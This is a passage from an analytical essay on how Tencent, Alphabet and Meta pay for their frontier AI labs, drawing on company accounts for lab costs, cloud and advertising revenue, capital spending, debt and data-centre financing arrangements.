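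Share buybacks are the most obvious spending to cut, since a company can stop them without breaking a promise. Tencent bought back 35.4 million shares for HK$21.1 billion in the September quarter of 2025, according to *Tencent quarterly growth surpasses forecasts due to strong gaming and AI demand*. Its later accounts suggest that buybacks slowed. The average number of shares, calculated by dividing profit by earnings per share, fell by about 48 million between the September 2025 and March 2026 quarters but by only about 22 million over the next two quarters. This evidence is weak because shares issued to staff also affect the count.

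If Tencent paused buybacks, it would miss a chance to buy its shares at a reduced price. They closed at HK$372.80 on the day of its November results, down about 40% since January. At that price, HK$21.1 billion would buy about 57 million shares. An investor who thinks the lab will pay off should regret Tencent missing that purchase, but presumably also wants Tencent to have the chips.

Tencent still held 231.7 billion yuan in cash and cash equivalents. 25号观察's *腾讯，想说爱你不容易* (2026) suggests it could also sell some of its stakes in other companies. Lau expects the finances to look much better from 2028, when Tencent will have finished the heaviest building and equipment should be cheaper. This forecast is more convincing for cash than for profit, because depreciation on the new servers will continue. Before the results came out, Guosen Securities, a Chinese broker, cut its forecasts of Tencent's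 adjusted net profit by 2% for 2026, 9% for 2027 and 12% for 2028.

### What advertising and games get back

Tencent credits AI with part of its growth in advertising. Better targeting raised ad prices in 2025, and advertisers used AI tools to produce more ads. By early 2026, an automated system called AIM+ handled about 30% of advertisers' spending. Tencent also said that AI had sped up content production and made marketing more efficient in its games business, but it gave no figures.

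Tencent's advertising growth probably owes little to the new AI products that lost 15.2 billion yuan. Advertising revenue grew by 21% in the September quarter of 2025 and by 19% a year later, while the loss on those products more than tripled. Tencent has a separate model for advertising, and it attributes some of the growth to people spending more time on WeChat's video service. A company without a frontier lab might have achieved much of this growth.

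AI also makes advertising more expensive to run. The gross margin of Tencent's advertising business fell from 57% to 52% over the year. Tencent attributed the fall to AI-related operating costs and the cost of content for its short-drama service. At the old margin, advertising's gross profit would have been about 1.8 billion yuan higher in the quarter. Tencent didn't say how much of that was due to AI, but the AI share is in addition to the 15.2 billion.

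AI's effect is even harder to see in games. Revenue from games in China grew by 11% in the September quarter, and revenue from games abroad fell by 9%. The segment that includes games became more profitable, but Tencent put this down to selling more games that it develops itself.

Xiaowei could tie the lab more closely to Tencent's older businesses. It had 30 million daily users in a limited test by November 2026, and Tencent wants to offer it to all 1.4 billion people on WeChat. Managers said that even at that scale it would cost less per quarter than Yuanbao had earlier in the year, because it runs on a small specialised model. They hope it will eventually add 10% or 20% to WeChat's revenue, which is several hundred billion yuan a year. If that happens, much of the gain could be counted as advertising and payments revenue, while the running costs are still counted under the new AI products.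 Tencent's profit figure without those products would then make the lab look more expensive than it is.

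## Alphabet: search advertising, cloud computing and Google DeepMind

Alphabet reports the cost of developing its AI models in a single line that also includes some head-office costs, so outsiders know less about its lab's current losses than about those of Alibaba's or Tencent's labs. They know much more about the lab's past finances because DeepMind began as a British company, and British companies have to publish accounts even when a foreign parent owns all their shares.

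### DeepMind's losses and the loan its parent wrote off

Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up founded in 2010, in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. DeepMind wanted to build general-purpose AI and had almost nothing to sell. Its accounts at Companies House, the UK's register of companies, give these figures in millions of pounds:

| Year | Turnover | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
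| 2017 | 54 | −302 |
| 2018 | 103 | −470 |
| 2019 | 266 | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | 44 |

DeepMind lost about £1.25 billion in the first three of those years. Most of its costs were for staff. In 2018 it spent £398 million on staff and related costs, nearly four times its turnover. Its parent covered the gap with loans, and in 2019 another company in the group, Google Ireland Holdings, waived repayment of £1.1 billion, including interest. An outside lender would normally have demanded shares in return, but Alphabet already owned all of DeepMind. The waiver moved no cash, since DeepMind had already spent the money.

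These losses may overstate what DeepMind cost Alphabet. Its turnover was what other Alphabet companies paid for its work, without outside buyers to test the price. For example, DeepMind's software reduced the energy Google used to cool its data centres. If Google saved more than it paid DeepMind, the difference added to Google's profit instead of reducing DeepMind's losses.

The profit in 2020 is just as hard to take at face value. DeepMind's turnover tripled that year, while its costs rose only from £717 million to £780 million. The turnover was payment from other Alphabet companies for research, not revenue from new customers. It exceeded costs by about 6%, which looks like the result of a cost-plus contract, in which a parent reimburses a subsidiary's costs and adds a small margin. Such contracts are common because tax authorities expect companies in a group to charge each other roughly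 what unrelated companies would. If Alphabet had paid the same as in 2019, DeepMind would have lost more than £500 million.

DeepMind reported profits again in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Alphabet was still paying for the lab, but through fees instead of loans.

### The attempt to win independence

DeepMind's founders spent years trying to loosen Google's control. They argued that a single company shouldn't control AI as powerful as the systems they hoped to build. One of their ideas was a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use. In May 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the talks had failed and that DeepMind had told its staff in April.

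Their finances gave them little bargaining power. An independent DeepMind would have needed Alphabet to keep paying hundreds of millions of pounds a year for a lab it no longer controlled, or other backers willing to pay as much. But money may not have decided the matter, since Google also had an obvious interest in keeping research it expected to use.

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google Brain, an AI research team inside Google. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, took charge of the combined lab, Google DeepMind. A separation would now be much harder, since the lab includes people who had always worked for Google. The British company's accounts also became less useful for estimating the lab's costs, because many of Brain's researchers worked in California.

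### What "Alphabet-level activities" contains

Alphabet used to report DeepMind under "Other Bets", a segment for speculative businesses such as Waymo's driverless taxis. In 2023 it moved the lab's costs into its central costs, which it now reports as "Alphabet-level activities". In its filing for the June quarter, Alphabet (2026) lists the AI costs in this category as staff pay and "technical infrastructure usage costs associated with the development of our general AI models".

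The annual figures below, in billions of dollars, come from Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*, and those for the third quarter of 2025 come from its *Form 10-Q* (2025). The Alphabet-level figure for the latest quarter is total operating profit minus the results of the three segments. That calculation uses a $2.05 billion loss on Other Bets, taken from Lounge Toritaro's *Alphabet（GOOGL）2026年Q3決算【3階建て米国株シリーズ第5回決算】* (2026). The Google Services segment includes Search and YouTube.

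| Operating profit | Google Services | Google Cloud | Other Bets | Alphabet-level activities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 95.9 | 1.7 | −4.1 | −9.2 | 84.3 |
| 2024 | 121.3 | 6.1 | −4.4 | −10.5 | 112.4 |
| 2025 | 139.4 | 13.9 | −7.5 | −16.8 | 129.0 |
| Third quarter 2025 | 33.5 | 3.6 | −1.4 | −4.5 | 31.2 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 39.2 | 11.1 | −2.1 | −7.7 | 40.6 |

The Alphabet-level loss grew by about 71% in a year, to an annual rate of more than $30 billion. The quarterly loss was over three times what Tencent lost on its new AI products in the same quarter. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Alphabet's, unlike Tencent's, consists almost entirely of costs and includes share-based pay.

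The lab could cost more or less than the amount on this line. It could cost less because the line also includes philanthropy, redundancy pay, some fines, and part of the company's finance, personnel and legal costs. According to Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*, which segment bears a legal charge depends partly on the size of the charge and the business involved. Alphabet recorded a $1.0 billion charge for two European fines in its latest quarterly filing, and some or all of that may be in the $7.7 billion.

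The lab could also cost more than this line shows, because the line covers only "certain" shared research and includes developing models but not running them for customers. The cost of running Gemini falls under Google Services when it writes an answer at the top of a page of search results, and under Google Cloud when a business uses it through the cloud. The cost of engineers who adapt the models for one product can also count towards that product's segment. Gemini subscriptions count as revenue for Google Services, so the Alphabet-level line doesn't show how much the lab's users pay.

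Alphabet shares out the cost of its data centres, including depreciation, mainly by use, headcount or revenue. Google DeepMind therefore presumably pays close to cost for its chips, and would look considerably more expensive if it paid market rent.

The line is also hard to compare across years. It has included Google Brain's costs only since the second quarter of 2023, and in 2024 Alphabet added more teams that build models. Both changes exaggerate the growth. But the 2023 figure also includes most of about $3.9 billion in charges for redundancies and unwanted offices, which makes the starting point too high. The lab's costs have probably grown faster than the line since 2023.

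### How far cloud customers now pay

According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion. That profit was about $3.5 billion more than the Alphabet-level loss. Cloud profit had been almost $1 billion less than the Alphabet-level loss in the same quarter a year earlier, and $7.5 billion less in all of 2023.

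Comparing the two makes sense for the same reason as at Alibaba. Google Cloud sells Gemini to businesses but doesn't bear the cost of developing it, so the segment's 36% operating margin overstates its profitability. Google Cloud would still make a profit, with a margin of about 11%, if it had to pay for everything in the Alphabet-level line. That would charge it too much, since Search uses Gemini too.

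Whether this ends the cross-subsidy depends on what the customers are buying. A bank that pays to use Gemini is buying the lab's product, so its payments count towards the lab's revenue in Faulhaber's test. Customers who rent Google's chips to run their own models, buy complete systems of TPUs (Google's own AI chips) or pay for office software such as Gmail aren't buying anything from the lab, and Google could serve them without having one. Alphabet doesn't publish how much cloud revenue comes from each kind of purchase. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that sales of TPU systems contributed meaningfully to growth in the latest quarter. Part of the improvement therefore has little to do with DeepMind.

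Cloud customers probably don't yet pay for the expansion of the data centres, either. If half of Alphabet's $51.4 billion of capital expenditure in the quarter was to serve these customers, in line with their share of its machine-learning computing in 2025, that half came to $25.7 billion. Google Cloud's profit plus its depreciation gives an estimate of the cash it had available. Even if all of Alphabet's $8.4 billion of depreciation on property and equipment belonged to Google Cloud, the total would be only $19.5 billion before tax. The other $6 billion or more would have to come from advertising or investors.

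That gap may close, because customers have already signed contracts for much more. At the end of June, Google Cloud had $513.9 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Alphabet expected just over half of its total backlog to turn into revenue within two years. If the same share applied to Google Cloud, its existing contracts would bring in about $32 billion a quarter, slightly more than the segment's current revenue. By September, Alphabet's total backlog had grown to $567.7 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

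Google has invested in some of these customers. The backlog includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake, and Google also has a stake in Anthropic, which rents its chips. Alphabet had also given $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar promises for other companies' data centres and power equipment. If tenants of those data centres stop paying, Alphabet may have to pay in their place. Cloud customers are paying a larger share of computing costs, but Alphabet still bears part of the risk that they can't pay.

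### Whether AI helps or harms Search

Google Services made an operating profit of $39.2 billion in the third quarter, about five times the Alphabet-level loss. Search is by far the largest business in Google Services, so AI's effect on Search matters more to Alphabet's profits than Google DeepMind's costs do, and a small percentage change in Search can outweigh a large change in the research budget.

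In July, Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, reported that Search revenue had grown 17% and pointed to two AI features (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). AI Overviews are written summaries that appear with the search results, and AI Mode lets people search by conversation. In October he said that AI was also increasing the number of searches, which was growing at its fastest rate in five years. Search revenue reached $63.4 billion in the quarter, 12% more than a year earlier. This growth suggests that chatbots were not quickly replacing Search.

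But growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Analysts had expected 15%, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Revenue rose by less than $0.1 billion between the second and third quarters, compared with about $2.4 billion a year earlier, so seasonality doesn't explain the weakness.

Paid clicks, Alphabet's term for the number of times people clicked on an advertisement, rose 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months of 2026. The average price of a click rose 4% in both periods. The slowdown therefore came from clicks, not prices, even though the number of searches was growing unusually fast.

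One explanation is that people get what they need from an AI answer before they reach an advertisement. Another is that AI leads people to ask more questions of a kind that never attracted many advertisers, such as questions about homework. Those extra searches would cost Google money to answer but would not reduce its revenue. The published figures would look much the same in either case.

Growth in YouTube's advertising revenue also slowed, from 13% to 9%. AI search answers are unlikely to have caused that, so a general weakness in advertising may account for part of the slowdown in Search. But the number of advertisements Google showed on partners' websites and apps fell 14%. AdSense, which places ads on websites, shrank, while AdMob, which places them in apps, grew, as would be expected if AI answers sent fewer people to websites. The direct loss to Google was small, because the price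 per advertisement rose 14% and these partners supplied only about 9% of advertising revenue in the second quarter.

One weak quarter isn't enough to show that AI is damaging Search, and other things could also damage it, including a court order that requires Google to share some search data with competitors. The evidence that AI helps Search isn't much stronger. Most of it comes from Google and concerns the number of searches more than the revenue from them.

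The size of the cross-subsidy depends heavily on how much revenue AI adds to Search. Search revenue rose by 12% over the year. If it would have fallen by 5% without AI, the AI features added about $9.6 billion of revenue in the quarter, before subtracting the cost of running them. That is more than the entire Alphabet-level loss. If Search revenue would have grown by 12% anyway, the features added no revenue.

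Google probably needed AI features to keep people from taking their questions to chatbots. It may not have needed a frontier lab to provide them, since a search company can license a model from someone else. A fair estimate of DeepMind's contribution to Search would compare it with that cheaper alternative, and would probably be well below $9.6 billion.

### Why Alphabet borrowed and sold shares

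Alphabet's operating profit rose 30% to $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, partly because a $3.5 billion European fine had reduced profit a year earlier. Without that fine and a $1.0 billion charge in the latest quarter, profit would have grown about 20%. Net profit fell, mainly because of paper losses on investments, which 凤凰网's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026) attributes to stakes in companies such as SpaceX and Anthropic.

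Operating cash flow fell 13% from a year earlier to $42.3 billion, while capital expenditure more than doubled to $51.4 billion. Free cash flow was therefore −$9.1 billion, down from −$5.9 billion in the second quarter.

In July Alphabet made an unusual payment of $5.2 billion for a European fine dating from 2018, which accounts for more than half of the shortfall. Changes in working capital, such as stocks of goods and unpaid bills, used $17.4 billion of cash in total. Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September, and may consist largely of TPU systems awaiting sale. Without the changes in working capital, Alphabet would have had about $8 billion left after its capital expenditure.

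Even so, the next few quarters look harder to fund. Rijo calculates that Alphabet has to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the last three months of 2026 to meet its plan for the year. Operating cash flow has averaged about $42 billion a quarter in 2026, so at that rate it would fall short by $21 billion to $31 billion. Alphabet expects capital expenditure to reach $300 billion in 2027, or an average of $75 billion a quarter.

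It has been raising money ahead of that spending:

| When | What Alphabet sold | Amount raised, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Common shares, including 10.0 to Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's former company | 30.5 |
| June 2026 | Preferred shares that convert into common shares in 2029 | 19.0 |
| Third quarter 2026 | Common shares | 12.4 |
| Third quarter 2026 | Notes, a form of debt | 28.7 |

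The $41.1 billion from the third quarter alone was more than four times that quarter's shortfall. Alphabet also stopped buying back its shares, although it still had board approval to spend $69.5 billion on them.

At the end of June, Alphabet held about $155 billion in cash and bonds, not counting its shares in other companies, but it had promised to spend far more. By the end of September its purchase commitments had reached $924.4 billion, up from $707.0 billion three months earlier. It had also signed another $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that had not yet begun. Most of the purchase commitments in June were for long-term supplies of equipment, which Alphabet generally expected to receive by 2030. It will probably have to pay for much of this equipment before customers pay to use it.

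Alphabet has to pay for the money it raises from lenders and investors, unlike the money it earns from Search. Its interest expense was $1.3 billion in the June quarter, up from $0.3 billion a year earlier, and its new preferred shares pay 6.25% a year, or about $1.2 billion. Investors can also refuse to provide more money. After the October results, Alphabet's share price fell by more than 11% in after-hours trading, which cut its market value by more than $280 billion and made any further share sale more expensive.

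Still, these investors have little say over DeepMind. Like Alibaba's investors, they bought a stake in the whole company, and half of the common shares sold in June have no voting rights. Alphabet's only promise about the money was to use it for general purposes, including AI infrastructure.

This capital spending has hardly begun to reduce Alphabet's profit. Alphabet starts to depreciate equipment when it is ready for use, and at the end of June it owned $122.8 billion of buildings, servers and other property that weren't ready yet. If about 60% of that is servers and network equipment, as in the data centres already running, depreciating these items alone over six years will add about $3 billion a quarter to expenses. DeepMind's share will appear in Alphabet-level activities as it starts to use the new machines.

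## Meta: a lab paid for almost entirely by advertising

Meta's revenue was $64.6 billion in the quarter ended 30 September 2026, and almost 98% of it, $63.1 billion, came from advertising. These figures come from Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！* (2026), a Chinese translation of Meta's call with analysts. Another $1.1 billion came mainly from subscriptions and WhatsApp messages that businesses pay to send, and $0.4 billion from glasses and headsets. Advertising's share was the same in 2025. Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Meta set up in 2025 and which trains the Muse family of models, depends on advertisers for nearly all its funding. Cloud customers help pay for Alphabet's and Alibaba's labs, and games help pay for Tencent's.

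Meta's advertising business is growing quickly. The company showed 10% more advertisements than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each. But that income has to cover other obligations as well as the lab. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that on the day Meta released its results in October, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. Meta plans to appeal, but if it loses, the penalty would use up more than two months of the whole company's operating cash flow.

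### The cloud business that Meta might start

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, said in the company's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that it was getting many offers for its computing power at well above what it had paid. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta stock drops 10% as free cash flow gets crushed*, took this as confirmation that Meta would enter the cloud business. But Zuckerberg spoke only of "potentially selling compute directly" and thought it would be foolish to sell all of it for a quick profit, because selling a model's output earns a higher margin. Susan Li, the finance chief, said in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026) that she had no definite timeline.

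Meta's nearest thing to a cloud business so far is the Meta Enterprise Platform, launched in September. Dina (2026), in *“Next major pillar”: Zuckerberg launches Meta Enterprise Platform*, reports that it will sell Muse and other AI tools to businesses. That gives Meta another source of revenue if the lab's models are good, but little protection if they aren't. A company with an established cloud business, by contrast, can rent its chips to a rival lab when its own models disappoint.

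Outsiders have offered to rent Meta's computing, and the rent Meta turns down is part of what the lab costs. Zuckerberg described the offers as a "significant premium" over Meta's cost, and Li, later the same day, described them as "multiples" of it. If an hour of computing costs Meta $1 to provide, the full cost of using it for the lab is $1.30 if outsiders would pay a 30% premium, or $2 if they would pay double. Meta itself rents computing from cloud companies because it can get that capacity sooner than it can build its own.

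### Where Meta counts the lab's costs

Meta reports two segments: Family of Apps, which contains Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and "other services", and Reality Labs, which contains virtual and augmented reality products, including smart glasses. Neither definition mentions the AI lab, but nearly all of the lab's costs must be in Family of Apps. In its results for 2025, Meta (2026) predicted that spending on infrastructure and technical staff, particularly for AI, would drive most of the growth in costs in 2026, and that the growth would occur in Family of Apps.

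The segment figures in investingLive's *Meta Q3 2025 results ($META)* and 杨 (2026), in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*, fit that prediction. Between the September quarters of 2025 and 2026, costs in Family of Apps rose from $25.8 billion to $37.2 billion, excluding a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health, while costs at Reality Labs fell from $4.9 billion to $4.6 billion.

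Family of Apps made a profit of $27.0 billion before the legal charge. If the lab cost $5 billion in the quarter, the rest of the segment earned $32 billion. If it cost $12 billion, the rest earned $39 billion. The published profit is consistent with either figure. Unlike Tencent, Meta doesn't report its profit without AI products, and unlike Alphabet, it doesn't report model development costs in a central line.

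A rough calculation suggests that the lab costs at least several billion dollars a quarter. Meta's depreciation and amortisation came to $6.4 billion in the June quarter. Epoch AI estimates that the lab uses about 52% of Meta's running AI chips, which would put its share at about $3.3 billion, with a range of $2.1 billion to $5.1 billion. This includes some depreciation on offices and other things the lab hardly uses, but it leaves out researchers' pay, electricity and rented computing, which probably add up to more.

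Reality Labs' finances are much easier to judge. It lost $17.7 billion in 2024, $19.2 billion in 2025 and $4.1 billion in the latest quarter, on revenue of $0.4 billion. Meta expects it to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. Zuckerberg said in October that Meta would slow its investment in virtual reality and prioritize "personal superintelligence", his name for a highly capable AI agent for each user. Outsiders will be able to see how far Reality Labs' losses fall, but not the increase in the AI lab's spending.

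Even the Reality Labs figure may become harder to interpret. Zuckerberg expects Muse to help sell subscriptions to buyers of Meta's glasses. If Meta counts those subscriptions as Reality Labs revenue, the segment's loss will shrink because of models that Family of Apps paid for.

### Following the cash through 2026

The next table gives amounts in billions of dollars. They come from several of Meta's announcements, including its June-quarter accounts (Meta (2026)), and from Gerut and 杨. Some are differences between published totals.

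| Quarter ended | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 51.2 | 20.5 | 40% | 30.0 | 19.4 | 10.6 |
| December 2025 | 59.9 | 24.7 | 41% | 36.2 | 22.1 | 14.1 |
| March 2026 | 56.3 | 22.9 | 41% | 32.2 | 19.8 | 12.4 |
| June 2026 | 60.8 | 18.8 | 31% | 31.9 | 31.1 | 0.8 |
| September 2026 | 64.6 | 13.0 | 20% | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |

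Operating cash flow grew by less than $3 billion over the year, while capital expenditure grew by more than $15 billion. Lower taxes helped cash flow, as Meta paid $2.0 billion of income tax in the first half of 2026, down from $5.5 billion a year earlier.

The last three months of 2026 will probably be worse for free cash flow. Meta has to spend another $49 billion to $59 billion to meet its spending forecast of $135 billion to $145 billion for the year. If operating cash flow only matched the $36.2 billion of a year earlier, it would fall short of that spending by $13 billion to $23 billion. Meta expects record revenue in the quarter, which should reduce the gap somewhat.

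Free cash flow also leaves out two regular payments. In the June quarter Meta paid $1.4 billion in dividends and $4.3 billion in taxes on shares it had given to staff. These payments left it about $4.9 billion short, even though its free cash flow was still positive. Meta spent $30.1 billion buying back its own shares in 2024 and $26.2 billion in 2025, but it bought back none between October 2025 and June 2026.

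Part of the cost of starting the lab doesn't appear in Meta's operating profit or free cash flow. In the June quarter of 2025, Meta spent $15.1 billion on stakes in unlisted companies, mostly to buy 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data. Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, then came to run Meta's AI work.

Meta spent $21.7 billion on research and development in the June quarter of 2026, up 67% from a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s AI bill swallows nearly all of its free cash flow* (2026). That was 36% of revenue, compared with 27% a year before. The figure is a poor estimate of the lab's budget because it also covers Reality Labs and the engineers who work on Facebook and Instagram.

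Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in May and spent $1.2 billion on severance. By the end of September it had 66,775 employees, 15% fewer than a year earlier (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). These cuts can pay for only a small part of the AI build-out. If we assume each job cost $400,000 a year, Meta would save $3.2 billion a year, less than a tenth of its capital expenditure in the September quarter alone. The remaining employees also cost more. Share-based pay rose 58% in the June quarter, even though Meta had slightly fewer employees, and Li attributed the growth in pay, excluding severance, to technical hires, particularly in AI.

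She also listed the cost of "third-party AI tokens" among the main reasons for higher expenses. AI companies usually charge for their models by the token, which is a short piece of text. Meta's advertising income therefore pays for some use of other companies' models as well as for its own. A good enough Muse model could save Meta part of that outside spending, but Meta hasn't published how much it spends.

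### AI spending and the legal charge

Meta's operating profit fell by $7.5 billion between the two September quarters because of the $9.9 billion legal charge. Without the charge, profit would have risen 11%, to $22.9 billion.

Even without the legal charge, operating profit would have grown more slowly than revenue, which rose 26%, because Meta spent more, mostly on AI. The operating margin fell from 40% to 20%. The charge accounts for about 15 of those 20 percentage points and higher costs for the other 5. Without the charge, Meta would have earned $22.9 billion, or about $3 billion more than that if it had also kept its old margin. That $3 billion is a reasonable guess at how much the heavier spending reduced the quarter's profit. It doesn't include much of the lab's cost, which was already in the accounts a year earlier.

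In the June quarter, similarly, operating profit fell 8% but would have risen 9% without legal charges of $2.4 billion and the severance payments. In October, Meta raised its forecast of total expenses for 2026 by $10 billion, almost exactly the size of the settlement charge. Its forecasts now imply an operating profit of $76 billion to $83 billion for the year, compared with $83.3 billion in 2025. Without the settlement, Meta would be on course to beat its 2025 profit comfortably.

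The settlement explains much less of the fall in cash. Gerut reports that Meta will pay the states about $18 billion over the next decade, so it has yet to pay most of the money. Capital expenditure reduces cash first and profit later, through depreciation. In the June quarter, Meta's capital expenditure was almost five times its depreciation and amortisation. If the assets it buys with the roughly $140 billion it plans to spend in 2026 last an average of six years, depreciation on them alone will reach almost $6 billion a quarter. Buildings last longer than six years, and chips may not last that long. AI will therefore take a larger share of profit in 2027 even if Meta stops increasing its spending.

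### Bonds and the Hyperion data centre

Meta sold $29.9 billion of long-term debt in the fourth quarter of 2025 and another $24.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At the end of 2025, its cash and securities exceeded its long-term debt by $22.8 billion. By the end of September 2026, it had $82.4 billion in cash and securities and $83.7 billion of debt.

Meta has to repay its bondholders whether or not Muse succeeds, and its advertising profits are large enough to cover the debt. Investors can therefore buy the bonds without judging the AI lab's prospects. An independent lab can't offer lenders that assurance.

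For Hyperion, a very large data centre campus in Louisiana, Meta used a more complicated arrangement. In October 2025 it formed a joint venture with Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, to develop about $27 billion of buildings and long-lasting equipment such as power and cooling systems. The arrangement works like this:

1. Meta put the land and the unfinished buildings into the venture. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of it and Meta owns 20%. Meta received $2.6 billion in cash from the venture in the last quarter of 2025.
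2. A company on Blue Owl's side borrowed most of the money by selling bonds, largely to the fund manager PIMCO. Meta is not the borrower, so the bonds aren't part of its $83.7 billion of debt.
3. Meta will rent the whole campus once it is ready. The first lease lasts four years, and Meta can then renew it or leave. The rent provides the money to repay the bondholders.
4. Meta guarantees the value of the campus for the first 16 years of operation. If it leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference, up to a limit.

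If the guaranteed value were $20 billion when Meta left and the campus were then worth $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion. Li said that the value of the guarantee declines over time and that the arrangement lets Meta reconsider its computing needs every four years.

This flexibility would probably be worth least if demand for AI computing collapsed, which is when Meta would be most likely to leave. Other tenants would then pay less for the campus, so the guarantee would cost Meta more. Meta presumably also pays for the flexibility through its rent, since Blue Owl and the bondholders want a return.

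Meta's capital expenditure also doesn't capture all of its build-out, because the Hyperion venture pays for the buildings. The $27 billion doesn't include the servers that will go inside them. In July 2026 Meta announced another venture, with the investment firm BlackRock, for a one-gigawatt data centre in El Paso, Texas. Li said then that operating cash flow was still the main source of funding. Meta has since announced a new class of non-voting shares, which it could sell to raise money, but it says it has no specific plans to do so.

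### Whether better advertising pays for the lab

Zuckerberg argues that AI is already paying for itself by making Meta's apps more engaging and its advertisements more effective. Separating two kinds of AI helps to test this claim. Ranking systems, which Meta used long before it set up its new lab, learn from people's past clicks, views and purchases to predict which post or advertisement they will respond to. Large language models, the kind that frontier labs build, learn from huge amounts of text and other material, and can identify what a post is about and why someone might like it.

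Meta has reported these gains, mostly for the June quarter. A conversion is a purchase or some other action that an advertiser wants.

| Where | Main technology | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook advertisements | Ranking, including a model called GEM, and models of users' interests | 8.3% more clicks, 15.7% more conversions |
| Instagram sessions | Ranking of Reels, its short videos | 0.15% more |
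| Time spent watching Reels, September quarter | More relevant recommendations | more than 4% longer |
| App advertisements on Instagram | Large language models, in early pilots | 1% more conversions |
| Choosing which ads to consider | A generative model | "notable improvements", no figure |
| Identifying the topics of videos | Muse models | "positive early results", no figure |

The biggest gains in advertising come from ranking systems. The only figure for gains from large language models is the 1% in the pilots, and Meta didn't say whether those pilots used Muse models. A licensed model might have done as well, as with Google Search.

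A 1% gain across all of Meta's advertising would be worth about $0.6 billion a quarter, before the cost of running the models. That is about a fifth of the rough $3.3 billion estimate of depreciation on the lab's chips. If the 8.3% increase in clicks applied to all of Meta's advertising and revenue rose in step, it would add about $4.8 billion a quarter. The real amount is certainly smaller, because the figure covers only Facebook and advertisers don't raise their budgets every time people click more. But ranking systems could quite plausibly earn enough to cover the cost of their computing.

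Meta's overall growth is better evidence for Zuckerberg's claim. In the September quarter, advertising revenue was $13.0 billion higher than a year earlier, and total costs, excluding the legal charge, were $11.0 billion higher. The extra advertising revenue therefore covered the increase in all of Meta's costs, including the lab's.

Much of that growth might still have happened without the lab. Revenue had already grown 26% in the September quarter of 2025 (Meta (2025)), before the new lab had released a model. In 2026, growth slowed from 33% in the first quarter to 28% in the second and 26% in the third, while spending rose. Maintaining 26% growth gets harder as a company gets bigger, and AI may have helped Meta do it. But Li also credited a better economy, more users and new advertising space on Threads, a social network that competes with X.

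The distinction between the two kinds of AI may matter less in future. Meta is developing recommendation systems that work more like language models, and it has begun testing whether Muse Wonder, its most capable model, can improve the ranking and advertising systems by itself. If that works, the lab's contribution could become large. For now, the case for a frontier lab rests mainly on products that Meta has just begun to sell. In July, Li argued that Meta could use its new computing power well "regardless of whether our models are on the frontier", and that being on the frontier would open up new markets.

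### From Llama to Muse

Before Muse, Meta's main models were called Llama. Most people and companies could download them for free, though the licence required the very largest technology companies to ask for permission. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so giving them away didn't reduce its revenue. Meta expected outside developers to improve the software around Llama. It also expected to avoid depending on another company's AI the way its apps depend on Apple's and Google's phones.

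Llama earned Meta almost nothing directly, so nearly all of the return had to come through Meta's other products. That was easier to accept in 2024, when Meta's capital expenditure was $39 billion, than it is at $140 billion.

Meta's new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 (Meta (2026)), and by July Meta was selling outside developers access to an improved version. Muse Wonder, which Meta (2026) calls its first frontier model, followed in October. Zuckerberg now describes training as a large fixed cost, and says a company with a leading model should therefore sell as much high-margin use of it as possible. Meta still releases some models openly, and people can download Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, but it now expects customers to pay for its best models.

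Meta also hopes to earn money from Muse, a personal AI agent it launched in August. Most people will use it free. Merchants will pay Meta a commission on purchases Muse arranges, and heavy users and businesses can buy subscriptions. By October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up, and about a quarter of them used it on any given day. Over a quarter of its users shopped with it, and the average order was more than $200.

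These numbers are good for a new product but tiny for Meta. If 2.5 million people each placed one $200 order and merchants paid a 5% commission, Meta would receive $25 million. Muse also needs so much computing that Meta hasn't yet launched it worldwide. Zuckerberg expects to make it at least ten times more efficient within a year and thinks it could become highly profitable within several years. Until then, he said, cash from the core business will pay for its expansion.

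He also expects Muse users eventually to bring in more than the several hundred dollars a year that Meta earns from each American user of its existing apps. He said this forecast counts revenue from Muse users across all of Meta's apps. Some of it will therefore be advertising revenue that Meta would have earned from them anyway.

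## ByteDance: a private company that publishes no full accounts

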